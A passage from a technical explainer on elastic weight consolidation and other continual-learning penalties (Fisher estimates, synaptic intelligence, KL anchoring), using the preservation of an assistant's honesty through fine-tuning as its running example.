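Suppose a model has only two weights, both at 0 after task A, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The new task pulls each of them toward 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)² per weight, and λ is 1. Training then minimises

½(θ − 1)² + ½Fθ²

for each weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 1/(1 + F). The important weight settles at 0.09 and the unimportant one at 0.91.

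A uniform penalty with the same average stiffness, 5.05, leaves both at about 0.17. If the quadratic penalty with the true Fisher values describes the damage to task A exactly, the results are:

| Penalty | Important weight | Unimportant weight | Added loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

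EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks. Changing the strength of the uniform penalty would not close the gap, because 5.05 already minimises the sum of the two losses. A weaker uniform penalty could match EWC's loss on B, but it would add 0.63 to the loss on A, almost eight times as much as EWC adds.

The advantage comes entirely from the difference between the Fisher values. If both were 5.05, EWC would be the same as the uniform penalty. The advantage also depends on the values being right. If the developer's estimates were swapped, the important weight would move to 0.91 and the added loss on A would be about 4.1.

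### Shuffled digits

The shuffled-digit experiment described earlier, known as permuted MNIST, was the first test of this contrast in a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three versions of the task in sequence, without returning to earlier data. EWC outperformed both plain training and a uniform penalty throughout.

The researchers also compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on longer sequences of tasks. Earlier work using dropout had managed at most two shuffles. To give dropout the best chance, they tried 50 combinations of settings and let its runs stop early. It still didn't work for more tasks, whereas the error rate with EWC grew only modestly.

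"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" measured how much the Fisher values for two tasks overlapped, to find out whether EWC gives each task its own weights. When the tasks differed only by a shuffle of the pixels in a small square in the middle of the image, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffle covered nearly the whole image, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. This makes sense because the shuffles change the pixels but not the ten possible answers.

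Permuted MNIST may be an unusually favourable test for this reason. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence and measured average accuracy over all of them at the end:

| Tasks | No protection | EWC | Training on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 44.4% | 70.7% | 89.5% |
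| Digits rotated by different angles | 46.3% | 48.5% | 89.8% |
| Photographs, five new classes per task | 40.4% | 42.7% | 68.8% |

EWC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on shuffled digits but less than a tenth on rotated digits and photographs. A likely reason is that the tasks within each of those two sets share many low-level features, so they compete for the same weights. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that on photographs the layers near the input hardly changed when a network learned a second task. Most of the forgetting came from layers near the output. Resetting those layers to their old values restored much of the accuracy on the first task, and EWC worked mainly by keeping them stable.

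EWC works better on shorter sequences of tasks. Van de Ven split MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs into five tasks each, with two classes per task. With the best λ, EWC raised final accuracy from 85.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 69.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10.

The network in these tests had a separate output layer for each task and was told which one to use. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) proves that penalties of this type cannot teach a network to tell apart classes it saw in different tasks unless someone supplies the task label, because training never rewards the network for separating them. An assistant gets no such label with a user's question. If it learned about unanswerable questions in one stage and answerable ones in another, EWC might preserve both lessons without teaching it to tell the two kinds of question apart.

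### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested EWC in reinforcement learning. For each experiment, they picked ten Atari games at random from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to play at human level. The agent played one game at a time for long stretches, in random order, and sometimes returned to an earlier game. At regular intervals, the researchers tested it on all ten games without letting it learn from the test.

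Each game's score ran from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Without the penalty, the agent forgot each game while learning the next, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned to play several games, although it did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each. The totals with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to games that EWC had protected, which suggests that it was building on what it had retained.

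EWC was only part of the system. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and some of its parameters were specific to each game. The agent also kept a separate store of recent experience for every game and used a module to recognise which game it was playing. Supplying the correct game label instead of relying on this module improved results only slightly. The penalty applied to a game only after 20 million frames of play, with a λ of 400 found by trial. The Fisher estimate used 100 small batches of experience.

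### Noise in the weights that should not matter

Because the method performed worse than separate networks, the researchers checked the Fisher values directly. They trained an agent on a single game, then added random noise to its weights while it played, drawing new noise at every time step. If the Fisher values are right, the agent should tolerate noise much better in weights with low Fisher values than in weights with high ones.

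They compared three patterns of noise. The first disturbed all weights equally. The second disturbed each weight in inverse proportion to its Fisher value, which mimics the changes that EWC allows. The third was confined to changes that, according to the Fisher estimate, had no effect on the network's output.

The agent always played better when the noise was scaled inversely to the Fisher values than when it was equal across weights, so the Fisher values contain information about importance. But noise that should have been harmless according to those values damaged its play as much as the inversely scaled noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that the estimate is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and they think this is probably the method's main limitation.

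Part of the explanation may be that the Fisher value describes only the effect of very small changes to the old weights. Suppose an output is the square of a weight that starts at 0. The slope there is zero, so the Fisher value is zero and EWC does not penalize changes to that weight. If the new task moves the weight to 1, the output changes by 1 but the penalty stays at zero. A low penalty during fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the honest assistant is still honest, which only a test of its behaviour could show.

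Fine-tuning could also do more damage than the noise did, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, while new training pushes steadily in one direction.

### Is there a good solution nearby?

EWC can work only if some weights near the old ones suit the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that such weights probably exist, because a large network has many more weights than a task needs and many different settings of them perform equally well.

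A change to the two-weight example shows why it helps to have weights that matter little to task A. Suppose the new task only requires the two weights to add up to 1, with a loss of ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Under EWC, the important weight moves to 0.009 and the unimportant one to 0.90. The sum reaches 0.91, and the added loss on A is only 0.04. Under the uniform penalty, the sum reaches only 0.28, because the penalty restrains the unimportant weight as strongly as the important one.

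Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the assumption in real networks. After training a network on one task, they continued from the same weights, training either on a second task alone or on both tasks together. The loss on the first task stayed low along a straight line from the first solution to the jointly trained one, but rose along the line to the solution trained on the second task alone. The pattern held for sequences of 20 tasks. Solutions that suit all the tasks therefore existed in a region where a quadratic approximation like EWC's remains accurate.

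Forgetting depended on whether the weights had moved in directions that affected the old task, not just on how far they had moved. After five tasks, the unprotected network's weights were closer to the first solution than the jointly trained network's weights were, yet the unprotected network had forgotten much more. This supports weighting changes by their importance to the old task.

It also helps to explain the poor results on rotated digits and photographs. Joint training found good weights in the same kind of network, so a solution existed, and EWC must have missed it because of its importance estimates or its settings. One danger is that the curvature changes as the weights move. In longer training runs, the unprotected network also first moved in directions that seemed to matter little to the first task, but it still forgot that task.

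The assumption has limits, because the straight path existed only when training for both solutions started from the same weights and the tasks shared some structure, such as similar image features or consistent labels. When Mirzadeh and colleagues removed all shared structure, they could no longer find a joint solution that a straight, low-loss path connected to the first one.

Even when a shared solution exists, a uniform penalty may not reach it. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, studied two linear regression tasks with the same ideal weights. They proved that a stronger uniform penalty reduces forgetting but leaves the second task less well learned, and that for some very dissimilar tasks no strength avoids both problems. If the second dataset barely constrains a direction that matters a lot to the first task, noise in the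 data can push the weights far in that direction. A uniform penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the weights from moving in directions that only the second task needs.

In theory, better weighting solves this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* that, for linear regression, the best weighting gives an error of the same order as an ideal estimator's, while a uniform penalty does not. Experimental results are more mixed. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites several experiments in which a uniform penalty did about as well as Fisher weighting, contrary to the original result on shuffled digits. Those findings are compatible with the theory if the Fisher estimates were poor.

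### When no shared solution exists

When no setting of the weights satisfies both the old task and the new one, EWC produces a compromise between them, as *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* notes. For example, early training might teach the assistant to admit that it doesn't know the answer to a question, while the new data reward a guess.

The developer can only choose where the compromise falls, by setting λ. In the original two-weight example, the important weight ends at 0.5 if λ is 0.1, at 0.09 if λ is 1 and at 0.01 if λ is 10. The penalty keeps it from reaching 1 even if 1 is the correct value and the old one was a mistake, because the Fisher value measures how much a weight affects behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good.

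A network can also run out of capacity after learning many tasks, even if they do not conflict directly. In the published version of their paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a linear network with 1,000 weights to memorise random patterns. At first, the network forgot the earliest pattern at about the same rate with and without EWC. As the number of patterns approached 1,000, forgetting became exponential under ordinary training but stayed slow under EWC, which retained more patterns overall. Well past 1,000 patterns, EWC did worse than ordinary training.

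The reason is that each new task adds stiffness and nothing removes it. In the two-weight example, the unimportant weight starts with a Fisher value of 0.1. If 99 further tasks each added another 0.1, it would be as stiff as the important one, and the pull that once moved it by 0.91 would move it by only 0.09. In the extreme case, a full network can neither recall its old memories nor store new ones, like the overloaded Hopfield network described earlier. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this with the digits or the Atari games, probably because those networks were well below their capacity.

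## Estimating which weights matter

EWC beats a uniform penalty only when its importance values identify the weights that the old disposition depends on. Developers estimate those values in several ways, so two teams that both report using EWC may be protecting quite different weights.

### Computing the Fisher values

Van de Ven compares several ways to compute a weight's Fisher value. For every possible answer to every input, the exact version squares the derivative of the answer's log-probability and multiplies the result by the probability that the model gives that answer. The procedure described earlier needs less computation because it uses only one answer per input, either sampled from the model or, in the "empirical" Fisher, taken from the training data.

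Suppose the honest assistant admits ignorance with 99% probability, and raising a certain weight by one unit raises the log odds of doing so by one. The log-probability of an admission then has a derivative of 0.01, and that of a guess has a derivative of −0.99. The exact Fisher value is

0.99 · 0.01² + 0.01 · 0.99² ≈ 0.0099.

Sampling gives the same value on average, but almost all of it comes from the one answer in a hundred that is a guess, and a small sample can easily include no guesses. The empirical value is only 0.0001 if all the training answers admit ignorance, but it would match the exact value if 1% of them were guesses. Defenders of the empirical Fisher rely on this kind of match, since a well-trained model's probabilities should be close to the frequencies in its data.

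Many implementations are cruder still because they square the combined gradient of a batch of examples, which is all that PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, normally returns. If the gradient for a weight is 1 on one example and -1 on another, the squares of the separate gradients average 1, but the square of the combined gradient is 0. Van de Ven thinks this batched version is probably the most common in continual learning research, because popular code libraries use it.

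On the split CIFAR-10 photographs, the choice made a modest difference:

| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 seconds |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 seconds |
| One sampled answer per example | 83.8% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical, in batches | 83.4% | 667 seconds |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 seconds |

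The EWC figures are averages over 30 runs, with standard errors of about 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions could partly be chance. Using only 500 examples reduced accuracy very little and saved most of the extra time. Van de Ven therefore recommends reducing the number of examples before switching to a cruder formula.

On the split handwritten digits, the versions performed about equally well, but the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. A developer who copies λ from a paper that used a different version could end up with almost no protection.

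The exact version is impractical for a language model because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 100,000 derivatives at every position in an answer. Wiest's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, included a version that samples one token per position.

Reusing numbers that training has already produced takes even less compute. Optimisers such as Adam keep a running average of squared gradients for every weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used these averages in place of the Fisher values and found that they did slightly better in three continual learning setups. Both did much better than a uniform penalty. However, someone who fine-tunes a released model can use this shortcut only if the original developer also released the averages.

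The empirical Fisher is also sensitive to wrong labels. Wiest trained small networks to separate two classes of points after flipping 5% of the labels. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance, because the networks fitted most of the other examples well, which made those examples' gradients tiny. A few bad answers in a set of honesty examples could determine which weights EWC protects in the same way. Wiest divided each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the output, which cut the flipped examples' share to 5%. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, the same change raised final accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1.

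### One penalty per task, or one for all

A single weight illustrates Huszár's objection that separate penalties count the first task twice. Suppose the weight is 0 after task A and every task has the same curvature. Task B pulls the weight toward 1, so it settles halfway, at 0.5. Task C also pulls it toward 1. Training on all three tasks together would put the weight at 0.67, the average of 0, 1 and 1.

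With separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5, the weight stays at 0.5. A single penalty with twice the stiffness, centred on 0.5, moves the weight to 0.67, the same value that training on all three tasks together produces.

If more tasks pull toward 1, the single penalty lets the weight rise to 0.75, then 0.8, and eventually close to 1. Under separate penalties it stays at 0.5. Huszár's single penalty follows Bayes' rule more closely, but it lets later tasks outweigh the first one. A developer who wants to preserve honesty learned early might prefer separate penalties because they are biased toward earlier tasks. Huszár also notes that choosing a larger λ for later tasks can hide this bias.

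Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the original EWC paper, replied in *Progress & Compress*. They pointed out that Huszár had reported no experiments and that the effect of moving the penalty's centre was unclear for real, nonlinear networks. They argued that the network would remember older tasks less well, because no penalty would tie the weights to their older values, and they demonstrated this effect. Moving the centre resembles resetting the reference policy, since both make earlier drift part of the new anchor.

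Schwarz and colleagues nevertheless adopted a single penalty in their own method, online EWC. After each task, it updates a running Fisher value for every weight:

F* ← γ · F* + F

where F is the value for the task just learned and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for the next task uses γF* as the stiffness and the latest weights as the centre. With γ at 0.9, the first task's contribution to F* falls to 35% after ten more tasks. This limits the build-up of stiffness that can stop a full network from learning, but it weakens the protection of honesty as quickly as that of any other old lesson.

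Online EWC stores one old value and one Fisher value per weight, regardless of the number of tasks. Using a separate penalty for each task need not take more space, because a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted. In practice, the two methods differ in where the penalty is centred and how much each task counts.

Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher values before adding them, so that a task does not get more protection merely because its raw values are larger. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) does this too, but sets γ to 1 so that earlier tasks' values do not decay. It rescales every task to the first task's average Fisher value, because using an average of one would have changed the effective λ by several orders of magnitude.

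### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

The Fisher value describes a weight's effect at the end of training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead measure how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss along the way. At every step, the trainer multiplies the slope of the loss for weight *i*, gᵢ, by the change in that weight, δᵢ. The weight's total contribution and its importance are

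ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢ · δᵢ

Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

where the sum runs over all training steps, Δᵢ is the net distance the weight moved, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty on the next task is c · Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², with *c* as its strength. Across several tasks, the method adds up the importances.

In a simple case, this recovers the curvature exactly. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½h(θ − θ*)² and training moves the weight a distance *d* to the minimum at θ*. The loss falls by ½hd², so Ω is h/2 when ξ is negligible. With c = 1, the penalty equals the original loss.

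For each weight, the method stores the old value, the running total for the current task and the importance from earlier tasks. It needs no separate pass over the data, but the trainer has to record the contributions during the original training, so a developer who has only the finished model cannot compute them.

If the record starts from a pretrained network, synaptic intelligence can underestimate the importance of weights that the network relies on but that barely change during further training, as Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses*. Synaptic intelligence can also overestimate importance, because gradient noise affects both the slope and the step that follows it. Their product then contains the square of the noise, which adds to the total even if the weight contributes nothing on average. Zenke and colleagues usually set *c* below 1 to compensate.

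Aljundi and colleagues' own measure is the sensitivity of the network's output:

Ωᵢ = average of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|

where f(x) is the network's vector of outputs for input x and ‖f(x)‖² is its squared length. The method stores one importance value and one old value per weight. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it for a finished model and keep updating it with inputs from real users. The exact and sampled Fisher share this advantage, but the empirical Fisher and synaptic intelligence do not.

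*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* identifies a weakness in using raw outputs to estimate which weights matter. Suppose a model gives three possible answers scores of 5, 0 and −10 before converting them to probabilities. The third answer has a probability of about three in ten million, but the length of the output vector is twice as sensitive to its score as to the first answer's. Memory aware synapses will therefore tend to protect weights that have almost no effect on current behaviour, which the paper calls redundant protection. For a safety disposition, this protection may not be entirely redundant, since the aim is partly to keep certain answers very unlikely.

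The paper compares the measures on image classes that arrive in stages, without telling the network which stage an image belongs to. Its own method reverses the sign of every score while computing the Fisher, which gives more protection to confident, correct answers. The table shows accuracy over all classes at the end:

| Importance measure | ImageNet subset, 50 classes and then five tasks of ten | ImageNet subset, five equal tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, five equal tasks |
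|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, separate penalties | 11.4% | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| Online EWC | 23.6% | 26.6% | 24.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 9.2% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Memory aware synapses | 21.1% | 45.3% | 20.0% |
| EWC, reversed scores | 66.2% | 54.8% | 28.7% |

Online EWC beat separate penalties in every setting the paper tested, which favours Huszár's side of the argument, although average accuracy does not measure how well the network remembered the first task. The baselines may also be weaker than necessary, because the experiments build on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found using the batched Fisher. Benzing's *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* presents theoretical and experimental evidence that EWC, synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses are surprisingly similar, so differences in implementation and tuning may explain part of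 the spread in results.

Reversing the scores also helped a model that answers questions about images and text. Training on four tasks in sequence reduced its accuracy on the first from about 68% to 18.7% with ordinary EWC, and to 33.6% with reversed scores. Both versions learned the last task equally well, so the better estimate improved retention without reducing plasticity. Even with reversed scores, the model lost about half of its original accuracy on the first task.

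Importance values also stop being useful if nearly every weight has a high one. In *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, to memorise and repeat patterns. The average Fisher value rose quickly with the length of the pattern, but not when they lengthened the input by padding it with zeros. Importance values from synaptic intelligence followed the same trend. Tasks that require a network to hold a lot in memory can therefore leave it too rigid to learn the next task. Most of today's language models have a different architecture, so this may not apply to them.

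### Weights that act together

All these measures assign importance to each weight separately, so they don't account for how weights combine. Suppose a disposition depends on the sum of two weights, and a change of *s* in that sum adds ½s² to the loss on the old task. Raising both weights by 1 changes the sum by 2 and adds 2 to the loss. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum, and therefore the disposition, unchanged. Each weight has a Fisher value of 1, so with λ at 1, EWC's penalty is 1 in both cases, although the first change adds 2 to the loss and the second adds nothing.

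The error grows with the number of weights. Suppose the disposition depends on the sum of 100 weights, and new training pushes each of them upward with a force of 0.5. A penalty based on the full Fisher matrix lets the sum shift by 0.5. With EWC's penalty, each weight moves by 0.5, so the sum shifts by 50. A λ of 100 would reduce the shift to 0.5, but it would also penalize every harmless combination of changes 100 times as strongly. A λ that still allows new learning can therefore leave a disposition almost unprotected if it is spread thinly over many weights.

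Some methods compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes a block-structured method that keeps correlations within blocks of weights, typically one block per layer, and ignores those between blocks. A layer that connects 400 units to 400 others has 160,000 weights, so its full block would have 25.6 billion entries. The method approximates the block with two 400 by 400 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, only twice as many as EWC stores for the layer's Fisher values. A network with this kind of penalty reached more than 90% accuracy over 50 shuffled-digit tasks. EWC reached 70.7% after 20 such tasks in the experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, although the two setups differed.

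A rank-1 estimate instead keeps a single direction in the space of weights. If *u* is that direction and α is a scale, the penalty is

(λ/2) · α · [u · (θ − θ*)]²

which takes one stored number per weight, plus α. In the two-weight example, *u* gives both weights equal influence, and the penalty is exactly right.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, argue that a rank-1 approximation of the Fisher matrix suits diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When the noise is strong, the gradients from different examples point in nearly the same direction. The researchers checked this in a model small enough for them to compute the full Fisher matrix. One direction dominated, and the error from keeping only the diagonal was nearly as large as the matrix itself at every noise level. They then combined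 the rank-1 penalty with replay, in which the old model generates images to train the new one. On ImageNet-1k, this more than halved forgetting compared with their baselines.

The result depends on a peculiarity of diffusion models. In a model whose gradients point in many directions, a rank-1 penalty would leave most of a disposition unprotected, because the penalty is zero for any change orthogonal to *u*.

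### Which data define importance

To estimate which weights matter for honesty, a developer has to choose inputs that call for honesty. Questions with no valid answer, like those Shi and colleagues used, are an obvious choice. But some weights may affect honesty only in other situations, such as reporting that a long coding task has failed. With only those questions as inputs, the estimated importance of these weights would be close to zero, and EWC would do little to stop new training from changing them.

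Aljundi and colleagues describe this selectivity as a strength of their method, which preserves behaviour on the inputs it samples often and lets weights that matter only for other inputs change. Their example is a surveillance camera that always records the same kind of view, so its model can forget the others. The selectivity is a weakness when a disposition is supposed to hold across many situations.

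A broad sample has a different problem because, as Wiest notes, a single average can hide sensitivity that appears only on some inputs. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 10 on unanswerable medical questions and zero on everything else. If those questions make up 1% of the sample, the weight's average Fisher value is 0.1, and EWC treats it as unimportant. The sample may also miss rare situations altogether. A random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of a type that occurs once in a thousand.

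One of Wiest's variants gives extra weight to examples whose gradients point in new directions, which should help with rare inputs. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B on a sequence of language tasks, including classifying opinions and answering science questions. With the best settings found for each method, final scores averaged around 0.6, and forgetting on the same scale was 0.114 without a penalty, 0.076 with ordinary EWC and 0.005 with this variant. In a stricter evaluation, which chose λ on separate data, Wiest's correction without the extra weighting did about as well as ordinary EWC on language tasks. The tests measured task performance, so they don't show whether the variant protects honesty.

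Developers also have to decide which aspect of the output matters. The log-probability of a whole answer depends on its grammar and wording as well as its honesty, so the usual Fisher estimate gives importance to weights that affect only style. Wiest's derivation is more general. It lets a developer choose any quantity *s* that varies smoothly with the weights, and sets each weight's importance to

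average of (∂s/∂θᵢ)².

For the honest assistant, *s* could be the log odds of admitting ignorance rather than guessing. Wiest's experiments define what to preserve using only the training loss, so this choice of *s* is untested. Wiest also warns that a wrong specification can protect the wrong behaviour, such as the assistant's false claims of ignorance about medicine.

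## Anchoring outputs compared with anchoring weights

EWC resembles a KL penalty on the old task's inputs only when the weights change little. When they change more, the two methods can penalize the same loss of honesty by very different amounts. In practice they also cover different inputs, because trainers usually compute the KL penalty on the new task and EWC's importance values on the old one.

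### Where the two penalties agree

Let θ* be the weights after the old task and δ the change that new training makes to them. The KL divergence between the old policy and the changed one depends on δ. It is zero when δ is zero and never negative, so its slope at that point is also zero. The first term that matters for small changes is therefore quadratic:

D(π_θ* ‖ π_θ*+δ) = ½ δᵀFδ + smaller terms

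where δᵀFδ stands for Σ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ. The curvature is the Fisher information F because, averaged over the model's own outputs, the second derivative of −log π equals the square of the first derivative.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use this expansion to get from forgetting to a penalty on weights. They first prove that if rewards on the old task span a range B, the average reward there can change by at most B · √(K/2), where K is the total KL over a response, averaged over the old task's inputs. With B = 1, a total of 0.02 nats limits the change to 0.1, but a total of 2 nats limits it only to 1, which rules nothing out. They then replace the KL with its quadratic approximation and discard every entry of F off the diagonal, which leaves

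½ Σ Fᵢ δᵢ².

This is EWC's penalty with λ = 1, so EWC assumes that the weights act separately and change very little. The first assumption fails when a disposition depends on many weights together, as the previous section showed. The second can fail even with a single weight.

### A near-certain disposition

Suppose one number, a logit, sets the log odds that the honest assistant admits ignorance, and early training has brought the probability to 99%. The Fisher information for this logit is about 0.01, as in the previous section's example. The table compares EWC's charge for several changes with the exact KL in each direction:

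| Honest answers after new training | Fall in log odds | Quadratic formula | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.42 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

At a probability of 99%, a small change in the log odds hardly affects the probability, so the Fisher information is low. At 50%, the Fisher information is about 25 times as high, but EWC keeps using the value it measured at the start.

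This affects how much each penalty limits change. Suppose new training pushes the logit down with a steady force of 0.05, and both penalties have a strength of 1. The share of honest answers then falls to 94% under a forward KL penalty and to 39% under EWC.

The problem gets worse as the disposition becomes more certain. If the assistant starts at 99.99%, the quadratic formula gives a penalty of only 0.004 for a fall to 50%, while the forward KL rises to 0.69 and the reverse KL to 3.9. A larger λ would help, but it would also make every other weight harder to change.

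*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* describes a related weakness, which it calls gradient vanishing. With the empirical Fisher, the importance of the weights behind a correct answer's logit is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the answer's probability. This factor is 0.0001 at 99% and 0.25 at 50%, so the weights behind an uncertain answer get 2,500 times as much protection as those behind a confident one.

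The paper's fix is to reverse the sign of every logit while computing the importance, which changes the 99% to 1% and the factor to 0.98. The factor for an undecided model stays at 0.25, so confident behaviour gets about four times as much protection as undecided behaviour. In the test on images and text described earlier, accuracy on the second of the four tasks fell from 73% to 52% with ordinary EWC, but only to 67% with reversed logits.

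The repaired values no longer approximate the KL. In the one-logit example, the penalty for a fall to 50% would be about 10, well above the exact KL in either direction, so the developer must choose λ by experiment. The stiffness also still does not change as the weights move.

### Which inputs an output penalty covers

An output penalty acts only on the inputs where the trainer computes it. In RLHF, these are the prompts of the current training stage, along with the policy's own responses. If a developer trains the honest assistant only on coding problems, the penalty compares only the code that the two policies write. The assistant's honesty on unanswerable questions can then change without increasing the penalty, unless the change also affects the code.

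Learning without forgetting, a method introduced by Li and Hoiem, has the same limitation. It runs the old model on the new task's inputs and penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's predictions, so it needs no old data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapt it to language models by comparing last hidden states, the internal vectors from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Their penalty is

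β · ‖h(x) − h_old(x)‖²

averaged over the new task's inputs x, where h and h_old are the hidden states of the new and old models. LDIFS, another method that they list, similarly penalizes distance between the internal features of the fine-tuned model and the original. Penalties of this type can charge for internal changes that leave every output the same.

Dark experience replay instead keeps a small store of old examples. In the version that Alssum and colleagues use, each entry contains an unsafe prompt, the refusal that should follow it, and the logits that the old model produced. During fine-tuning, the trainer draws from this store and adds

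λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

to the loss, where f(x) is the new model's logits and z the stored ones. This covers the old disposition directly, at least on prompts like those in the store.

This penalty also protects near-certain dispositions well, because it measures the change in the logits without multiplying by the Fisher information. In the one-logit example, the penalty is 21 for a fall from 99% to 50% and 85 for a fall from 99.99% to 50%. But it penalizes logit changes just as heavily for tokens that the model would almost never produce, a fault it shares with memory aware synapses.

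Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting because trainers compute it on the wrong inputs. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, on five sets of recent problems in sequence, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy on each task immediately after the model learned it and at the end of the sequence:

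| Training method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual policy optimization (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

At this size, the KL penalty reduced forgetting from about 11 points to 6.5. But across three model sizes, it consistently lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks and did not consistently raise final accuracy.

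CPO, the researchers' own method, anchors weights without estimating Fisher values. After each task, it marks the weights that moved furthest, on the theory that reinforcement learning tends to move sensitive weights more. It then penalizes the absolute size of later changes to those weights. Unlike a spring, this penalty pulls equally hard at every distance, so a marked weight stays at its old value unless the new task pushes harder. Final accuracy fell to 57.4% with a squared penalty on the same weights, and to 56.2% with the absolute penalty on randomly chosen weights.

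CPO protects no weights during the first task, and after that it protects only weights that moved during the sequence. It therefore protects a disposition the model had before the sequence, such as honesty, only where that disposition depends on those same weights. Even so, a model trained with CPO averaged 64.3% on general tests of images and text, compared with 59.5% before the sequence and 50.9% after training with GSPO.

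### Which measure best predicts forgetting

In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL on the new task's inputs was a surprisingly good guide to what happened on old ones, although the results just described suggest it should be a poor one.

*RL's Razor* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old performance, so that poor tuning of one method would not skew the results. Six general benchmarks measured retention in the language models, and a drawer-opening task measured it in the robot model. Reinforcement learning's advantage in retention was largest in mathematics.

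The researchers then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under both methods. They used a small network that they could train to completion hundreds of times. It first learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any label with the right parity, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated how much of the variation in forgetting it explained:

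| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted squared change in weights | 0.58 |
| Squared change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Total absolute change in weights | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted change is essentially what EWC penalizes. Although the researchers computed its Fisher values on the old task, it predicted forgetting less well than a KL that used no old inputs. This may be partly because the quadratic formula is inaccurate for large changes. However, the comparison tested only prediction, in runs without EWC, and a mediocre predictor of forgetting can still be a useful penalty.

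In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Some of this relationship could arise because more aggressive training increases both KL and forgetting. An experiment with the small network gives better evidence that distance itself matters. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution of correct labels that was closest in KL to the original network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from these distributions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. The outputs a network learns therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

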